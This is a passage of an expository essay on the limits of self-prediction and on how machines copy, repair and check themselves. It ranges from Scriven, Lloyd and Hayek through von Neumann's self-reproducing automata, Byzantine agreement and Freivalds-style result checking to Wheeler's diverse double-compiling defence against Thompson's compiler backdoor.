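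In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out a different gap. The predictor and the chooser both need time to calculate, and each needs more time the longer the other calculates. Suppose, for simplicity, that following the other's whole calculation takes one more step than the calculation itself. A predictor with 1,001 steps can then finish predicting a chooser who has 1,000, but a chooser with 1,002 steps can copy that predictor's work and defy the prediction. Each can beat a given opponent by having more steps, but they can't both have more steps than the other.

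Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this, and without it his argument shows only that a particular predictor may lack the computing power to predict a particular chooser. Letting the chooser calculate for as long as necessary doesn't fix the argument, because if the predictor can do the same, neither ever finishes and the chooser never chooses.

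This reply defeats Scriven's claim about choosers who must reconstruct the forecast for themselves, but it doesn't apply to his head-turning experiment or to the contrary machine. In those cases the chooser reads or hears the finished forecast, which takes almost no time however long the calculation took, so a faster predictor would fail in the same way. A predictor with enough extra computing power can therefore overcome defiance by a chooser who must reconstruct the forecast, but to avoid defiance by one who could simply read or hear it, the predictor has to withhold the forecast or find a fixed point.

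### Finding out by deciding

The physicist Seth Lloyd later argued in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that self-prediction is difficult even for someone who isn't trying to defy the prediction. He treats a decider as a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. Since real decisions have deadlines, he counts a failure to answer within *T* steps as a no. For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by then must fight.

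Lloyd's proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem. As in the earlier argument about halting within *T* steps, a decider that could forecast its own answer before giving it could give the opposite answer. So any method that correctly predicts every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd thinks this explains why we feel free even if the world is deterministic, since in general we can find out what we will decide only by deciding.

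The qualifier "in general" is needed because the proof shows only that some decisions allow no shortcut. Lloyd himself writes that others may be predictable. Yet he also states without qualification that simulating a decision takes longer than making it. In his proposed test for whether people will regard themselves as free, he treats anyone who can reason about their own reasoning and claims to foresee their own decisions as a liar, which the proof doesn't support.

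Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew beforehand what he would order without simulating his brain, because his past orders were enough. He could have used the same evidence to predict his own order before opening the menu.

### Whether a classifier must be more complex than its objects

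Both Scriven and Lloyd relied on a decider that acts against a forecast. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made an argument without one in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He held that explaining something means classifying it, and that any classifier must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If so, no device can fully explain another device as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

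Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of criteria used to classify it. An object classified by ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it is red and whether it is heavy, has a complexity of ten. He measured the classifier's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the classifier has a complexity of 1,024.

But these are two different scales. Ten switches are enough to record which of the 1,024 combinations an object has. The object and the classifier's record each have ten yes-or-no headings and 1,024 possible combinations. The classifier also needs sensors and wiring, but their number can grow in proportion to the number of headings instead of doubling with each new heading.

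One of Hayek's illustrations has a similar weakness. He imagined a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. It can't display the number of different sums it can do, because 999,999,999 alone is the sum of 500 million pairs of numbers. But if we count only sums of two different numbers, the total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which has 18 digits, so the machine could show it in two nine-digit halves.

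Hayek also considered devices that classify other classifiers, and counting does limit these. With two yes-or-no headings there are four kinds of object. A simple sorter accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sorters. A device that responds differently to each of them needs 16 responses. A simple sorter has only two, so it cannot tell apart all the sorters of its own type. With ten headings there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sorters.

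Hayek's general conclusion doesn't follow, however, because a device that explains itself has to describe only one device. A single line, such as "accept everything heavy", can describe a sorter that handles a thousand kinds of object. Kleene's theorem also shows that a program can work out its own complete text, whatever else it does.

A narrower version of Hayek's conclusion is easier to defend. He distinguished an "explanation of the principle" from an explanation of the details. We can understand how waves form without being able to predict the shape of a particular wave. A brain might likewise understand the principle it works on but be unable to represent its full present state in one of its parts or to foresee all its own decisions. The counting argument and Lloyd's proof support these limits, at least for a brain that uses all its possible states and can run any program.

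Hayek also accepted that people who understood only the principle might build a separate machine that reproduced a brain's activity and predicted what the brain would do. He saw no contradiction in this, because the brain would no longer be explaining itself. But if the brain's owner could read the forecasts before acting, a correct forecast could be guaranteed only when some forecast would still come true after the owner had read it.

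## Machines that copy and repair themselves (1948–1976, with later results)

A machine that can't predict everything it will do may still be able to build another machine like itself. Von Neumann began to work out how in 1948, after noticing that two seemingly obvious claims about construction conflict. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. In his solution, a machine builds a complete copy of itself from a stored description. This also matters for repair, because the machine can use the same description to replace a single broken part.

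### A description used twice

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, describes an imaginary machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and tools for joining and cutting. The machine has three components. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, runs B and then A, attaches the duplicate to the new machine and separates both from the original machine.

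If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, then A + B + C, given φ(X), produces X with φ(X) attached. When X is A + B + C itself, the machine with its own description, φ(A + B + C), attached produces another A + B + C with the same description attached, which is a complete copy. Von Neumann pointed out that this isn't circular, because he had specified what A, B and C do with any description before giving them their own.

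The description does not include itself. In a later version, the machine occupies a rectangle on an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. The description lists the state of every cell in the rectangle, which takes at least 2*m* + 12 cells for a rectangle of *m* cells. A ten-by-ten machine needs a description at least 212 cells long, which can't fit in the 100 cells it describes. Von Neumann put the description beside the rectangle, and the copier makes another one for the new machine.

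*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says this double use is how to avoid a paradox of self-reference. A interprets the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. The two-line Python program above similarly uses its stored text twice. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

Von Neumann considered what happens if a random change alters one element of this system. A change in A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly, but the description is still correct, so a repairer could use it to rebuild the damaged component. A change in the description of A, B or C leads to a faulty next generation that can't reproduce. He also let the description include an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. If a change turns the description of D into that of a different device, all later generations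 build that device instead. Nothing in the machine marks the change as an error, and von Neumann compared it to an inherited mutation.

Von Neumann left the grid design unfinished. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, reports that Thatcher later completed it and simplified some components, and that Codd's design used fewer cell states but needed a more complicated constructor. A machine that copies only itself can be much simpler. Langton, in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, presents one whose description circulates in a loop, and concludes that a machine can reproduce itself without being able to build every possible machine.

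### Descriptions found by inspection

A machine could also try to copy itself by inspecting its own parts instead of reading a stored description. Von Neumann thought this would usually fail. To inspect a component, the machine must send it signals and observe the response, but a working component may react by changing other components before the machine has inspected them. A stored description doesn't change while the machine reads it. He also suspected, without proving it, that a general method for copying machines by inspection would lead to a logical paradox of the diagonal kind.

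In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore showed that experiments on even a tiny machine can destroy the information they are meant to find. His example amounts to a box with a lamp, two buttons and four internal states:

| State | Lamp | After the left button | After the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the box is in state A and we see only that the lamp is off, so it could be in A, B or C. If we press the left button, the lamp lights, which rules out B. But A and C both lead to D, so no later test can show which of them the box started in. If we press the right button instead, the lamp stays off, which rules out C, but A and B both lead to C. The first press changes the box's state, so we can't test the original state with both buttons. With a second box in the same state, we could press left on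 one and right on the other, and the two results together would identify A.

This effect is one reason Calude and colleagues rejected self-inspection as a general method. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some different machine would give the same results, as with the counter that might reset at 901. But he also showed that an experiment can identify a machine's behaviour if we know in advance how many states it has and that it can get from any state to any other. So self-inspection can work when the system already has enough information about what it might be.

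Von Neumann's suspicion does not hold in general. Taylor notes in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that Laing, and later Ibáñez and colleagues, designed systems that reproduce by self-inspection. He also points out that copying a description is itself a kind of inspection, made easy because a description is a single line of symbols. A machine that inspects all of itself needs every part to remain unchanged while being read. Inspection also poses a problem for repair, because a machine that copies a worn gear produces another worn gear, whereas a stored description can specify the gear as it was before it wore down.

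### Three copies and a vote

A description helps a machine replace a broken part once something has found the fault. Von Neumann observed in 1949 that engineers designed computers to stop at the first error. The engineers then split the machine into two halves, worked out which half had made the mistake, and repeated this until they found the faulty part. This method becomes harder with two or three faults and fails with many. Organisms keep working despite many errors. Von Neumann thought this probably required them to monitor and reorganise themselves and to have parts that can act independently, though he added that such parts may come to work against one another.

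In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann treated errors as a normal part of a machine's operation. The simplest version of his approach is to run three copies of a component and take a majority vote, which corrects an error without anyone having to find it. Suppose each copy gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time.

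The voter is also a component that can fail. If it reverses the result 0.1 percent of the time, the total error rate is about 0.13 percent. Most of those errors come from the voter, so extra copies would help very little.

A better design has three voters as well, so that the next vote can correct a mistake by one of them. If a calculation has 100 steps and an error in the result of any step ruins the final answer, a single copy of each component fails to produce the right answer about 63 percent of the time. With three copies and one voter at each step, the calculation fails about 12 percent of the time, and with three voters at each step, about 3.5 percent. Most of the remaining failures occur when two of the three signals reaching the voters are wrong at the same step. All three voters then pass on the same wrong answer, and later votes can't detect it.

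Von Neumann's more general method carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and treats it as a 1 if nearly all of them carry a 1. According to the summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), the error probability approaches zero with enough redundancy. This holds only if the components are reliable enough. Suppose three inputs are each wrong with probability ½ − *d*, where *d* is very small. A perfect vote reduces the error probability to about ½ − 1.5*d*, but a voter that reverses its result with probability *ε* multiplies the 1.5*d* advantage over chance by 1 − 2*ε*. Voting therefore improves such a weak signal only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*ε*) is greater than 1, so *ε* must be less than one in six. With worse voters, repeated voting brings the error probability of any signal toward ½.

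These figures also assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from a shared power supply that makes all three copies wrong together. The vote is then wrong at least 0.1 percent of the time, more than three times the earlier figure, and adding copies on the same power supply would not lower that minimum. If the copies share a design mistake, they can all give the same wrong answer every time a certain input comes up, and the voter cannot distinguish this from a correct unanimous answer. So the majority is an external reference for a fault in one copy but not for a fault that all the copies share.

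### Which strand is wrong

If there are only two copies, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which copy to change. The bacterium *E. coli* faces this problem when it copies its DNA. The two strands of DNA carry matching sequences of four chemical letters, with A opposite T and G opposite C. Before dividing, the cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each. If it puts a T opposite a G by mistake, the letters don't fit properly, and a protein called MutS recognises the mismatch. But the mismatch looks the same whether the G or the T is wrong. A repair system that chose a strand at random would make the mistake permanent half the time.

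The cell distinguishes the strands by a chemical tag, a methyl group, that one of its enzymes attaches to the A wherever the sequence GATC occurs. The enzyme takes a while to tag new DNA, so for a short time after copying, only the parent strand has tags. During that time, another enzyme can cut the untagged strand near the mismatch. The cell then removes the stretch that contains the wrong letter and rebuilds it by copying the parent strand. Robert Wagner and Matthew Meselson suggested in 1976 that missing tags might direct repair to the new strand, and later experiments confirmed this. In those experiments, the bacteria repaired either strand when neither had tags, and repaired few mismatches when both did.

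The parent strand is inside the cell, but it serves as an outside reference for correcting a copying mistake because the mistake didn't alter it. The repair system needs the tags to identify the parent strand. Even with the tags, the system would preserve an error that was already in that strand.

The intended version has a similar role in a recent experiment with software agents. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that had to exchange messages to complete a shared task. The environment supplied an echo of what an agent had sent, and the agents learned to keep a record of the message they had meant to send and to detect when the two differed. This comparison can reveal a transmission error but not a mistake in deciding what to send. Similarly, a language model whose conclusion conflicts with its own assessment still needs a reason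 to trust one over the other.

### Ashby on changing one's own organisation

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, argued in 1962 that no machine can change its own organisation. He defined a machine by a rule that gives its next state for each present state, and he called this rule its organisation. Suppose a machine seems to replace a bad rule, *f*, with a better one, *g*. If its state includes whatever triggers the switch, then "follow *f* until the trigger, then follow *g*" is one rule that the machine has followed all along. If its state doesn't include the trigger, the change must come from something else coupled to the machine.

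A thermostat with a night timer illustrates both cases. At a room temperature of 18 degrees, it turns the heating on by day but not at night. If we count only the thermostat as the machine, its rule changes and the timer is the outside cause. If we count the timer as part of the machine, one unchanging rule covers day and night. The device is the same in both descriptions, and the timer may be in the same casing as the thermostat.

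Ashby's conclusion is correct given his definitions, but it doesn't show that a machine needs outside help to repair itself. A program that rewrites its own text changes the computer's state, because the text is in memory, but the computer's rule for executing instructions stays the same. One part of a machine can likewise reorganise another. The argument does show that some rule always governs how the machine changes itself. A fault that alters this rule may also alter the machine's response to the fault.

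### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If that claim were true in a strong sense, a machine that regulated itself would have to be, or contain, a model of itself.

Their theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In a greenhouse, for example, the system could be the weather outside and the outcome the temperature inside. The regulator opens a vent in hot weather, does nothing in mild weather, and switches on either a gas heater or an electric one, at random, in cold weather. Every response leads to 20 degrees inside, so the regulator is as good as possible.

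If the two heaters led to different temperatures, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always using one of them. An optimal regulator therefore chooses at random only between responses that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that make these random choices as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators have exactly one response to each kind of weather, such as opening the vent when it is hot, doing nothing when it is mild and using the gas heater when it is cold. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses a model.

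Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof therefore doesn't support the original paper's title. The proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and the one with two heaters is just as good. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original theorem assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. The proof also uses "model" so loosely that, if heating were the best response in all weather, a heater that was always on would count as a model of the weather. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the strong version, that effective regulation requires an internal model, but denies that such a model makes a machine conscious.

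Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does apply to every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of "model". Their regulator is an agent coupled to an environment. They count it as good if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

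Suppose a thermostat warms a room by one degree per step while on and lets it cool by one degree per step while off. It switches off at 24 degrees and on at 20. Once it is running normally, "on" occurs only at temperatures from 20 to 23, and "off" only at temperatures from 21 to 24. We can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24, so the thermostat's belief remains true when it switches.

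The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. The theorem lets an observer attribute a belief to it, but the belief never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in. The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent and its goal. Even when an agent regulates itself, as an animal does with its body temperature, the theorem lets an observer attribute to it a model of its environment, not of itself. Neither theorem therefore implies that a self-repairing machine needs a complete self-model.

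*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) discusses Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose temperature is regulated without a thermometer or a dial. Its dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while its white daisies reflect sunlight and cool it. When the sun brightens, white daisies spread and keep the temperature within the range in which daisies grow. That range serves as the dial setting. If a mutation shifted it for all the daisies, the system would not detect the change, just as the thermostat could not detect that its dial had slipped.

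Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, perfect regulation against a class of disturbances requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and a heater's dial is set to 20. A simple controller warms the room above the outside temperature by four times the error, the gap between the dial setting and the room temperature. The room settles at 18 degrees, where an error of 2 produces the 8 degrees of heating needed to stay there. It can't reach 20, because with no error there would be no heating.

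A controller that adds half the current error to *h* at every step does reach 20. An error of 2 degrees falls to 1, then to ½, and keeps halving as *h* approaches 10. The controller's model of the disturbance is the stored value of *h*, which stays constant when the error is zero, just as the cold outside stays constant. If the disturbance were a regular wave, the controller would need a component that can produce a wave of the same frequency.

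But this model doesn't provide the reference, so the improved controller is as vulnerable as the earlier thermostat to a sensor that reads three degrees low.

### A memory that repairs itself

The computer scientist Peter Gács provided the strongest counterexample to the claim that self-repair needs outside help. Gács (1986) noted that information stored anywhere in an unreliable computer decays, so the computer must actively maintain it. The hardest version of the problem is to store a single 0 or 1 forever in a cellular automaton, a row or grid of identical cells. All the cells update by the same rule, which uses only a cell's own state and the states of its neighbours, but at every step each cell has a small chance of taking a wrong state.

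Local voting isn't enough to repair a row of cells. Suppose every cell should hold 0, and each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours. A lone 1 disappears at the next step, but two 1s side by side survive, because two of the three votes for each are 1s. A grid is easier to repair. If each cell takes the majority of itself, the cell above and the cell to its right, then any finite patch of 1s shrinks from its top right corner until it is gone, provided no new faults interfere.

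In 2001 Gács published a rule that works in a row of cells. It groups the cells into blocks, and each block simulates one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. The cells of the second automaton also form blocks, which simulate a third, and so on. Higher levels correct damage that is too large for lower ones. This hierarchy consists only of patterns in the cells' states, so faults keep damaging it and the cells must keep rebuilding it. An infinite row can preserve the bit forever, while a finite row eventually loses it, though a longer row can keep it for much longer.

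The row has no outside repairer, but it does have an external reference: the rule that determines how the cells rebuild a damaged block. Faults change the states of cells but never the rule. The surviving cells provide the rest of the reference, since they still hold the bit. This works only if faults are rare and widespread damage at one moment is extremely unlikely. If one event replaced the whole pattern with the pattern for the opposite bit, the row would preserve that bit just as well. In a physical computer, faults can also damage the circuits that carry out the rule, and the proof doesn't cover that.

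### A robot that relearns its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that worked out the arrangement of its own body. The robot moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. It then chose a new movement for which the best candidates predicted different results, so that the next test would eliminate some of them. After several rounds, it used the best candidate to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model by the same process and found another gait.

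The robot used the kind of self-inspection that von Neumann distrusted. This could succeed because the designers had given the robot a simulator and a limited range of bodies to consider. Moore's experiments can similarly identify a machine when we know enough about it in advance. The robot also needed only an approximate model of how its parts were arranged, not a model of its full state.

The tilt readings were the reference for the self-model. They depended on the actual body, the floor and gravity, so they changed when the robot lost part of a leg but were still accurate. If the tilt sensor had been faulty, the robot would have searched for a body that fitted false readings. The self-model contained no standard for what the body should be. After the damage, it represented a robot with a short leg, and the robot searched for a new gait because its designers had given it the goal of moving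 forward.

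## How computers came to check one another and themselves (1967–2009)

The robot that relearned its own shape depended on a tilt sensor that no other part of it checked. Its designers could have added a circuit to test the sensor, but that circuit could fail too. *An End-to-end Approach for the Automatic Derivation* (2009) gives an example from ordinary computers. Most of the faults that Intel had recently published for its Core processors were in exceptions (a processor's signals that something has gone wrong) and other fault-detection hardware, and many of the workarounds switched the detection off.

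If every checker needs its own checker, the series never ends. Engineers avoided this by having the units of a system test one another or by checking a program's answers against a mathematical law.

### Units that test one another

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien considered a computer made of units that can test each other. The testing unit reports whether the other works or is faulty. A working tester is always correct, but a faulty one may report either result. Someone then collects the reports and tries to identify the faulty units, knowing only that there are at most *t* of them.

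Suppose three units each test the other two, and at most one unit is faulty. If A is faulty, B and C each report that A is faulty and that the other works, while A's own reports may be anything. B can't be the faulty unit, because C would then be working and would have reported B as faulty. The same reasoning clears C, so A must be the faulty unit.

Two units can't determine which of them is faulty by testing each other. If A and B each report that the other is faulty, it may be that A works and B's report is false, or the reverse. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because both cases can produce the same reports every time. A cell has the same problem when it finds a mismatch between two untagged strands of DNA.

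The argument extends to any 2*t* units. Suppose half are faulty, and each half reports that all its own members work and all the other half's are faulty. The reports could be the same if the other half were the faulty one. So identifying up to *t* faulty units takes at least 2*t* + 1 units.

Preparata and colleagues also proved that 2*t* + 1 units are enough if every unit tests every other. The proof uses a loop of units in which each reports that the next one works. If any unit in the loop works, its report is correct, so the next unit works too, and so on until all of them are shown to work. The loop's units therefore either all work or are all faulty. At most *t* units are faulty, so at least *t* + 1 work, and these all report one another as working. A loop of *t* + 1 units therefore always exists, and it is too large to be all faulty. Its units must all work, and because they have tested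 all the other units, their reports identify every faulty one.

Not all of these tests are necessary. Each unit needs at least *t* testers, because with fewer, all of its testers could be faulty. For 13 units with up to six faults, 78 well-chosen tests identify all the faulty units at once. If a repairer needs to find only one faulty unit and can replace it before testing again, 23 tests are enough.

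The limit on the number of faults has to come from outside the system. Suppose units B and C are faulty, and each reports that the other works and that A doesn't. A repairer who assumes at most one fault will replace the only working unit. Mutual testing therefore gives the system an external reference only while the working units are in the majority.

### Units that send conflicting messages

This model assumes one shared record of the reports. Computers that communicate only in pairs have no such record, and a faulty one can send different messages to different receivers. Suppose several computers in an aircraft each measure the altitude and have to agree on one figure. If a faulty computer sends 1,000 metres to one and 2,000 to another, the two receivers may calculate different averages even though both work perfectly.

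In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked under what conditions working computers can, despite faulty ones, agree on a list with one value for each computer. All working computers must end up with the same list, and it must give the correct value for each working computer. The entry for a faulty computer can be any value.

Three computers can't tolerate one fault, though Lamport later recalled, in a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, that people had generally assumed they could. Suppose C is faulty and sends 1 to A and 2 to B. A and B then send each other the values they received. A now has a 1 from C and a report from B that C sent 2. A can't tell whether C sent conflicting values or B is misreporting. If B is faulty, C's true value is 1 and A must record it. A therefore has to record 1 in both cases, and by the same reasoning B has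 to record 2, so their lists differ. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty computer can keep its messages consistent with what each receiver has already received.

A fourth computer solves the problem. Suppose D is faulty and sends 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. After A, B and C exchange what they received, each has two 1s and one 2, so all three record 1. If D sends three different values, all three find no majority and record a blank. D also can't corrupt the entry for a working computer. If A sends 5 to everyone and D misreports it, B still receives 5 from both A and C, so it records 5.

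In general, reaching agreement when *t* computers are faulty takes at least 3*t* + 1 computers in total, and the method uses *t* + 1 rounds of messages. The extra *t* computers make up for the lack of a shared record, but they don't help find the faulty ones. The working computers can agree on a list without learning which computers are faulty. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease recast the problem in terms of generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call such faults Byzantine.

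Digital signatures remove the need for the extra computers. A digital signature is a code, attached to a message, that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. If C has to sign its messages, B can pass on the 2 with C's signature, and A can pass on the signed 1. A and B can then both detect that C sent conflicting values, so both record a blank. With signatures, the method of Pease and colleagues works for any number of faulty computers.

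The working computers may still need a majority for the next step. If they take the middle value in the list as the altitude, faulty entries can move it anywhere once they outnumber the correct ones. This may be why Lamport's note gives 2*t* + 1 computers as sufficient with signatures. A signature also shows only who sent a value, so it can't reveal that an altimeter is wrong.

### Checking an answer for less than it cost

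Mutual testing needs several machines, but a single machine can easily check some answers. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Suppose a program multiplies matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications, and repeating it to check C would double the work.

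Freivalds's check tosses a coin for each column of B and adds together the columns whose coins come up heads. It then multiplies A by this sum, which takes only a million multiplications. If C is correct, the result equals the sum of the same columns of C.

The check never rejects a correct product, and if C is wrong, it detects this at least half the time. Suppose column 5 of C contains an error, and the coins for all the other columns have already been flipped. Including column 5 would change the two totals by different amounts, so they can't match both with it and without it. At least one result of the last coin flip therefore exposes the error.

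Each repeat with new coin tosses at least halves the chance of missing an error. The University of Washington course notes *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* describe this as an exponential gain in correctness for a linear increase in computation. Twenty repeats bring the chance below one in a million and take about 20 million multiplications instead of another billion.

This guarantee requires that the errors in C don't depend on the coin tosses. A malicious program that had access to the tosses beforehand could put all its errors in columns that came up tails, and the check would always pass.

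### Why a checker must differ from the program

In 1989, Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* developed a general theory of such checks. Their checker examines a program's answer to one input, and may run the same program on related inputs. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always decides whether a program computes the right function. A checker avoids this limit because it judges only one answer. The program may still be wrong on other inputs, so each new answer needs a new check.

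Blum and Kannan required the checker to differ from the program it checks. Running the program twice can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a programming mistake gives the same wrong answer both times. Writing a second program for the same job is better, though Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that its programmer may make the same mistake.

It is hard to define exactly when two programs are different, so the theory uses running time. Apart from its calls to the program, the checker must take less time than any correct program for the job would need, so it can't be calculating the answer by itself. Freivalds's check for matrices does about one thousandth as many multiplications as the usual method.

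### A program that corrects its own answers

A checker can reject a wrong answer, but it doesn't find the right one. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that, for some functions, a program that is usually right can be used to correct its own wrong answers.

Consider a dial numbered 0 to 99, where counting past 99 returns to 0. Let *f*(*x*) be the position we reach after *x* steps of 7 from 0. For example, *f*(40) is 80, because 7 × 40 = 280, which is 80 on the dial. This function is linear, meaning *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all *x* and *y*.

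Suppose a program P is meant to compute *f* but gives wrong answers for five of the 100 inputs, including 40. Running P on 40 again gives the same wrong answer, but we can instead choose a random number *r* and compute P(40 + *r*) − P(*r*). If *r* is 83, then 40 + *r* is 23 on the dial. If P is right about both numbers, it returns 61 for 23 and 81 for 83. Subtracting gives −20, which is 80 on the dial, the correct answer for 40.

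Since *r* is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so is 40 + *r*, and P has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about each. The chance that it is wrong about at least one of them is at most 10 percent. This is worse than P's average error rate of 5 percent, but it holds for every input, including those P always gets wrong.

We then repeat the procedure nine times with a new *r* each time and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least five trials fail. If each fails with probability 0.1, the chance of this is

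126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than 0.1 percent. Each whole number at the start of a term counts the ways to choose which trials fail.

Unlike a vote among identical copies of a component, this vote can correct a design mistake, because each trial runs P on different, randomly chosen inputs. But P must err on fewer than a quarter of its inputs. At a quarter, at least one of the two calls in a trial may be wrong half the time, so the majority is no longer reliable.

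### What the program cannot supply

To use this method, we need to know that P is usually right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test checks this by choosing random numbers *x* and *y* and testing whether P(*x*) + P(*y*) = P(*x* + *y*). It rejects P if the equation fails too often, and it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

A program that takes steps of 8 instead of 7 always passes the linearity test, though, and self-correction would make its wrong answers more consistent. So a further test, which this program always fails, checks whether P(*z* + 1) is 7 more than P(*z*) for random *z*.

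The step test isn't enough on its own either. Suppose P is correct from 0 to 49 but adds 3 to every answer from 50 to 99. It is wrong for half of all inputs, but the step test fails only when *z* is 49 or 99, which is 2 percent of the time. The linearity test fails about 62 percent of the time, so the two tests together catch both programs.

Random tests still leave a range of uncertain cases. Warmbrand gives figures for a program that multiplies two numbers on a dial. The test very probably passes a program that errs on at most one input in 864, and very probably rejects one that errs on at least one in 16. Between those rates, either result is possible. His corrector splits both numbers at random, so each trial calls the program four times. If the program errs on one input in 16, a trial fails at most a quarter of the time, so the majority answer from enough trials is still reliable.

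The external reference here consists of the algebraic law and the known step of 7, which a bug in P can't change. The random numbers must also come from outside P. If *r* were always 83, the nine trials would be identical, and the vote would add nothing. For systems that must respond quickly, Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest generating and storing random numbers in advance, which works as long as P's errors don't depend on them. P must also give each input a fixed answer, since a program that could adapt its answers to earlier questions might defeat the vote.

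Finally, we have to trust the part of the program that adds, compares and counts votes. It can be much simpler than P, which makes it easier to prove correct. *An End-to-end Approach for the Automatic Derivation* similarly proposes very simple checking circuits in place of the complicated ones that processor makers struggle to test. In principle, every checker still needs another to check it, but the last one can be small enough to examine fully.

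Many useful programs have no such law. The method works for multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials because we can combine the answers to random inputs into the answer we want. Nobody knows how to combine a program's translations of random sentences into a correct translation of one particular sentence.

### Compilers and their source code

Programmers usually check a program by reading its source code, but the computer runs machine instructions that a compiler has translated from that code. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often use an existing version of it to compile the next. Thompson observed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can carry a defect that its source code doesn't show.

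The source code then correctly describes what the compiler should be, but recompiling it may not remove the defect, because the compiler doing the recompiling is defective. Wheeler writes in the abstract of his dissertation that even complete analysis of the source code will not find the defect.

His remedy was to use a second compiler of independent origin. Wheeler described the method in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) and developed it further in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The first step is to translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, but its machine instructions will usually differ because compilers translate the same code in different ways.

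For this reason the method needs another step, in which the newly made compiler translates the same source code again. Suppose the suspect compiler was made by translating its own source code with itself, and the translation always gives the same output for the same input. If neither compiler has a hidden defect, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, though the cause may be an ordinary bug. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler has a defect with the same effect. Programmers can then read the source to look for any remaining defects.

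The second compiler only has to translate this one source code correctly. It doesn't have to be better than the suspect compiler, and it can be slow, produce inefficient programs and have bugs that don't affect this translation. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

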